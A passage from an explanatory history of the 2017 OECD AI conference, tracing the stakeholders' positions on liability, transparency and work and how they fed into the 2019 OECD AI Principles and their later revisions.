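| Danger that nobody could have discovered | A defence in most countries | Still generally a defence, but later knowledge also counts while the maker keeps control |

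A maker keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, so the mower's maker could no longer rely on the machine having been safe when it left the factory. The maker can still try to rebut each presumption, and the visitor must show more than the injury itself to prove a defect.

The EU therefore answered Freeman's question in favour of evolution, keeping the model Ingels had called broadly appropriate and changing the rules on evidence and timing. It did less about the gap that interested Borges. The new directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a claim against the family for using the mower carelessly still depends on national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims over AI in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

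### The closing session

Rotenberg told the final session that policymakers should focus on AI's effects on the public and institutions. He feared growing polarisation and inequality, and he wanted the OECD to develop a comprehensive framework like its Privacy Guidelines. CSISAC thought the framework was urgent because organisations were deploying AI faster and several policy projects were already under way.

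Anna Byhovskaya of TUAC wanted humans to keep control of AI's development. She also brought up market concentration, data ownership and companies' business models, and said skills mattered for equality among workers. In its briefing, TUAC added that the public would not accept radical disruption "led by a few" and that employers should share any productivity gains fairly.

TUAC also asked for a "just transition", an idea unions first developed for climate policy. When a government closes coal mines for everyone's benefit, the miners should not bear all the losses. TUAC applied this reasoning to AI, which might eliminate jobs, weaken rights at work or damage local economies. Its request went further than the jobs session, where the panel had mostly discussed skills and movement between jobs.

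ITAC, speaking for the technical community, favoured standards and certification for algorithms and wanted designers to build ethical values into their systems. It warned that open access would not always be possible and linked this to how well intellectual property law could adapt.

BIAC also took part, but CSISAC's account of the session includes nothing that the business representative said. The closest evidence of BIAC's position is the company speakers' advice about existing technology and their complaint about data protection. Neither amounts to opposing all regulation, and the company speakers were not necessarily speaking for BIAC.

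The participants agreed most readily on procedure. The session's chair called the OECD the right forum for developing a policy framework, and CSISAC agreed. Byhovskaya stressed that many groups should take part. Zahn found an "astonishing amount of consensus" on the need for a global dialogue, which was easy to support because joining one commits nobody to anything.

Speakers disagreed about what form the rules should take. TUAC wanted "regulatory parameters" as well as ethical standards because it thought the law was failing to keep up. ITAC preferred tools that engineers can write and revise themselves, such as technical standards. These are more precise than laws and easier to update, but companies can ignore voluntary ones. Rotenberg wanted to imitate the Privacy Guidelines, which are not binding either, so his position was closer to ITAC's than it looks. Governments can also combine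 laws and technical standards by making certification compulsory for dangerous uses.

They disagreed more sharply about openness. Rotenberg wanted the public to be able to see how algorithms affect people, whereas ITAC recognized that some material would have to stay closed. Publishing a system's code or data can expose trade secrets and, as the OECD later noted, sensitive information about users. Confidential inspection is a reasonable compromise. Under the 2024 directive, for example, a court can order a company to disclose evidence to an injured person while protecting the company's trade secrets. But this helps one claimant at a time and gives the public much less than Rotenberg wanted.

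Speakers also disagreed about timing. Companies feared rules for machines that might never exist. Zahn thought the next few years were a critical opportunity, because governments might later find it hard to change the technology's course. TUAC shared the companies' dislike of hype but still wanted "proactive" policies.

The history of product liability supports parts of both arguments. European governments agreed the 1985 Directive before the web existed, and it remained usable for four decades because it based liability on the safety people could expect, whatever the technology. Its weak point was an assumption about technology, that a product is finished when it leaves the factory. Governments in 2017 could safely have started with rules about who pays and who must prove what, and waited to set detailed requirements for particular kinds of AI until they knew more about them.

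## How did the conference lead to the 2019 OECD AI Principles?

In May 2018, seven months after the conference, CDEP decided to form an expert group to develop principles for AI. The group's proposal became the basis for the Council Recommendation of May 2019. Most of the themes speakers raised were older than the conference, so it is hard to tell how much of the final text came from it.

### The conference summary

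The OECD (2018) published its summary of the discussions in August 2018 as Digital Economy Paper No. 270. CDEP had agreed to form the expert group three months earlier, so the published summary can't have prompted that decision, although delegates may have seen a draft. It came out in time for the experts' first meeting in September.

The OECD reported in the abstract that there was "broad agreement" that the rapid development of AI required national and international policy frameworks involving all stakeholders. Policy was meant to help people adopt AI, to promote innovation, growth, jobs and skills, and to provide safeguards that kept AI human-centric. The abstract ended with the speakers' concerns about transparency, discrimination, privacy, safety and liability.

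This goes further than the consensus on a broad conversation that, according to CSISAC, Frantz described at the end of the conference. The chair of the closing session called the OECD the right place to develop a framework, so the idea was raised in Paris. But by August 2018 the OECD was about to start drafting one, which may have influenced how its staff described the agreement.

The abstract does not mention market concentration, data ownership or companies' business models, which Anna Byhovskaya of TUAC had raised in the closing session. It also omits Zahn's takeaway from the conference that knowledge of AI and willingness to use it varied greatly around the world, because of culture as well as lack of money. The abstract treats jobs mainly as something for policy to "boost". The OECD's separate account of the jobs session is much gloomier and begins with the possibility of mass unemployment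 and lower wages.

The participants' accounts also have gaps. CSISAC did not mention economic growth or helping companies adopt AI, which the OECD put ahead of safeguards. Zahn covered the growth and safeguards that governments wanted from AI but left out the demands of the four advisory committees, so anyone who read only the abstract would not learn what unions and civil society wanted from governments.

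### The workshop in Geneva

On 20 December 2017 the OECD and Japan's communications ministry held a workshop, also called "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", at the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. One of the workshop's two proposers was a ministry official on secondment to the OECD, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2017 WS #93 AI* (2017). Wonki Min, a Korean official who now chaired CDEP, moderated the discussion before about 120 people.

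Karine Perset, an OECD economist, described the Paris conference in a talk that the live captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2017* (2017) mistakenly attribute to Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft. Perset said the conference differed from other events because it brought together so many areas of policy. Labour ministries, data protection agencies, consumer authorities and space agencies had all taken part. She mentioned concerns about competition and the "centralization of power", which the OECD later left out of the abstract. She also said trucking might lose jobs to AI within five years.

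Perset said the OECD would take stock of existing initiatives, begin its analysis in early 2018 and look for ways to measure AI's effects. It "might" then work on high-level principles, a non-binding framework that governments could use as a checklist when making policy. In January, an OECD spokesperson promised a report that built on the conference and said that follow-up work "may include" guidelines, according to Saez (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE*.

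In the workshop's official report, the OECD and the ministry wrote that participants agreed on the need for principles supported by governments, civil society, companies and researchers. Participants stressed safety, fairness, privacy, security and inclusiveness, all based on transparency and accountability. This list largely overlaps with the five values that the OECD adopted 17 months later. However, the organisers were reporting on their own workshop, and Japan had been promoting principles since 2016, so the agreement may have been less complete than they suggested. Nguyen, for example, wanted practical principles that engineers could apply, not high-level ones.

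### The expert group

According to the background section of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), CDEP asked the experts to "scope" principles that would foster trust in AI and its adoption, aiming for a draft Recommendation in 2019. Anne Carblanc had announced a similar timetable in 2016. Min chaired the group, known as AIGO, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology hosted one meeting and the AI ministry of the United Arab Emirates hosted another. The last meeting was in Dubai, as part of the World Government Summit.

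The OECD lists 55 participants. National delegations and the European Commission supplied 33 of them, though not all were officials. Japan, for example, sent Susumu Hirano, the professor who had presented its draft principles at the 2016 forum. Another 13 were invited experts, including Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind. The advisory committees filled the remaining nine places: four for business, two each for unions and civil society, and one for the technical community.

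At least four speakers from the Paris conference were members:

- Marc Rotenberg, for civil society
- Anna Byhovskaya and Christina Colclough, for the trade unions
- Konstantinos Karachalios of the IEEE, for the technical community

All four came through the advisory committees. The OECD also thanked "Doug Franz", presumably Douglas Frantz, as a consultative expert. Joanna Bryson is not on the list, although she spoke at the 2016 forum, in Paris and in Geneva.

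The four business members probably came from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. USCIB, an American business association, named those companies and wrote that their experts "actively shaped" the Recommendation. The companies were clearly present during the drafting, though USCIB has reason to emphasise its members' influence.

AIGO had one subgroup on what AI is and another on the life cycle of an AI system, from design to retirement. In October 2018 Perset and Nishigata showed a group of parliamentarians a provisional outline with three kinds of principle. General principles would cover areas such as well-being, transparency and accountability; operational principles would cover how people design, develop and run AI; and policy principles would cover areas such as innovation, access to data and international cooperation. The final text has five principles for everyone with a stake in AI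 and five recommendations for governments, with no separate operational group.

The same slides quote Garry Kasparov as saying "A good move by the OECD" beside the name AIGO. The quote is dated 4 September 2017, a year before AIGO first met. Either the date is wrong or Kasparov was praising something else, perhaps the conference he was about to open.

### Adoption and the companion book

CDEP turned AIGO's final document into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The Council adopted it on 22 May, at its annual meeting of ministers. All 36 OECD members at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

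In June the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Osaka and welcomed "G20 AI Principles" drawn from the OECD's text. This gave the ideas some standing in countries that had not adhered to the Recommendation, such as China and India. Sanae Takaichi had proposed international principles three years earlier at Takamatsu, also in Japan.

The OECD published its book *Artificial Intelligence in Society* the same month. In the foreword, the OECD named the 2017 conference, AIGO's discussions and the Recommendation as the book's foundations. The conference's influence is clearest in the book's citations of talks on liability and privacy. One chapter covers ten areas where people were rapidly adopting AI, including science, which had been a focus of the demonstrations in Paris. AIGO's main contribution was to the technical chapter, which uses the group's description of an AI system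 and its life cycle.

The book is not evidence that the conference shaped the Principles, because OECD staff arranged its policy chapter to support them. In October 2018, Perset and Nishigata still grouped the policy issues under the Going Digital project's headings, such as access, jobs and trust. By the time the book came out, the chapter used the Principles' headings, so material from 2017 appears under headings that the experts and governments settled on later.

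### Which themes became principles?

The table uses the ten headings of the 2019 Principles, which the OECD (2024) reprinted in a report to its Council. The last column shows where each theme came up before the conference.

| Heading in the 2019 text | At the conference | Before the conference |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Rotenberg's fear of inequality | Fear of a "winner-takes-all" technology at the 2016 forum |
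| Human-centred values and fairness | Discrimination, privacy, human control | Ethics, privacy and controllability in Japan's drafts |
| Transparency and explainability | Algorithmic transparency | Transparency in Japan's drafts; explainability at the forum |
| Robustness, security and safety | Security and safety | Both in Japan's drafts |
| Accountability | Responsibility and liability | Accountability in Japan's drafts |
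| Investing in AI research and development | Some governments' presentations | G7 ministers' promise at Takamatsu |
| Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Access to data | Worry at the forum that a few companies held the data |
| Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Adapting existing laws | Possible changes to policy frameworks, in the forum's background note |
| Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | The jobs session | Retraining and unemployment at the forum |
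| International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Calls for a global dialogue | Japan's proposal to the G7 |

The Recommendation is in places more specific than the accounts of the conference. It states that governments should consider controlled environments where developers can test AI systems before using them widely, and "data trusts", which are arrangements for sharing data safely and fairly. Governments should also give special attention to small and medium-sized companies. The Recommendation also adds the protection of natural environments.

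Rotenberg got a general framework like the Privacy Guidelines, but not the public openness he wanted. Under the Recommendation, those who build and run AI must give people "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", tell them when they are dealing with an AI system, and enable anyone it harms to challenge the result. These measures do little to reveal patterns across many decisions.

The unions got much of what they wanted on work. Under the Principles, governments should ensure a "fair transition" for workers, including through social dialogue (talks between employers and unions), and aim to have the benefits of AI "broadly and fairly shared". TUAC had made very similar requests after the conference, but it had also wanted regulation, which a Recommendation does not provide. Governments should also encourage competition, but the text contains no remedy for the concentration of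 markets and data that worried Byhovskaya.

The Recommendation's clearest omission is liability. It makes those who build and run AI accountable for its "proper functioning", but does not specify who must compensate an injured person or what that person must prove. The Recommendation also only partly meets the technical community's request, because it includes a role for governments in promoting technical standards but nothing on certifying algorithms.

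### What do the matches prove?

Every heading in the table has a precedent from before the conference. Transparency, for example, would almost certainly have been in the Principles even if the OECD had cancelled the conference. Even "human-centric" AI, the phrase most closely associated with the Paris discussions, was in the G7's Turin declaration a month earlier.

Better evidence would be an idea that appeared first in Paris and then in the Principles, and the best candidate is the fair transition for workers. Japan's principles were for developers and did not deal with employment, and the 2016 forum discussed job losses and redistribution more than talks between employers and unions. Colclough brought up such talks in Paris, and so did the OECD in its conclusions from the jobs session. However, Colclough and Byhovskaya both joined AIGO and could have argued for a fair transition there without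 the conference. A just transition was also an established union demand.

Liability received more attention in Paris than most subjects but is almost absent from the Recommendation, so prominence at the conference did not guarantee a place in the text. Governments may have thought that compensation was a matter for national courts and, in Europe, for the EU.

The conference may have had more influence on the half of the Recommendation addressed to governments. Japan's drafts offered little for this half, and Perset's account suggests that the conference brought in officials from the ministries that would have to carry it out. But the 2016 forum had also discussed public policy, and nobody has published a record of AIGO's debates that would show where each recommendation came from.

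In the background to the Recommendation, the OECD lists the 2016 forum and the 2017 conference among the work that demonstrated the need for a stable international policy environment, but does not trace any particular principle to either. Its 2024 report to the Council names the forum but refers to what followed only as "conferences".

### The Principles since 2019

The Council has revised the Recommendation twice. On 8 November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, mainly to clarify that the definition covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Under the new definition, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and it may keep changing after people start using it.

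On 3 May 2024 ministers revised the principles. They added references to misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens undue harm. This provision brought the text closer to the "controllability" in Japan's 2016 handout and to Byhovskaya's demand for human control. Ministers also replaced "human-centred values" in the headings with the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, although "human-centred" remains in the text below.

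The OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU, at the time of the revision. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 as one of ten adherents from outside the OECD, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025). Those ten and the OECD's 38 members add up to 48, although the OECD's overview of the Principles still lists 47.

The definition of AI is the part of the Recommendation with the clearest legal effect. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the OECD's revised wording, which helps determine what they cover. The definition owes more to AIGO's subgroup on what AI is, and to the 2023 revision, than to anything speakers are known to have argued in Paris.

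The Principles' effect on national policy is harder to measure. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, whereas 41 of the 46 adherents had one by January 2024. Many of them would surely have written one anyway as AI became more important. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye provide better evidence of the Principles' influence, because they reported drawing on them for their strategies.

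Since 2022 the OECD has used the name AIGO for a permanent working party of governments that oversees how adherents apply the Recommendation. Much of the OECD's recent work is meant to make the Principles more practical, as Nguyen had wanted in Geneva. In February 2025 it launched a voluntary framework for organisations developing advanced AI to report how they manage risks. The framework came out of the G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan began in 2023. The OECD has also published a common format for reporting AI incidents and a trial set of indicators that compare AI with human abilities. Its *Governing agentic AI*, from late 2026, uses reports under the second version of the framework to examine how organisations govern AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

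On 19 February 2026 the OECD (2026) released an index that measures countries' progress in carrying out the Recommendation. The same day it published guidance for multinational companies on checking their AI supply chains, products and services for possible harm. The guidance is not binding either, but all OECD members, 17 other governments and the EU backed it, according to AlgeriaTech.
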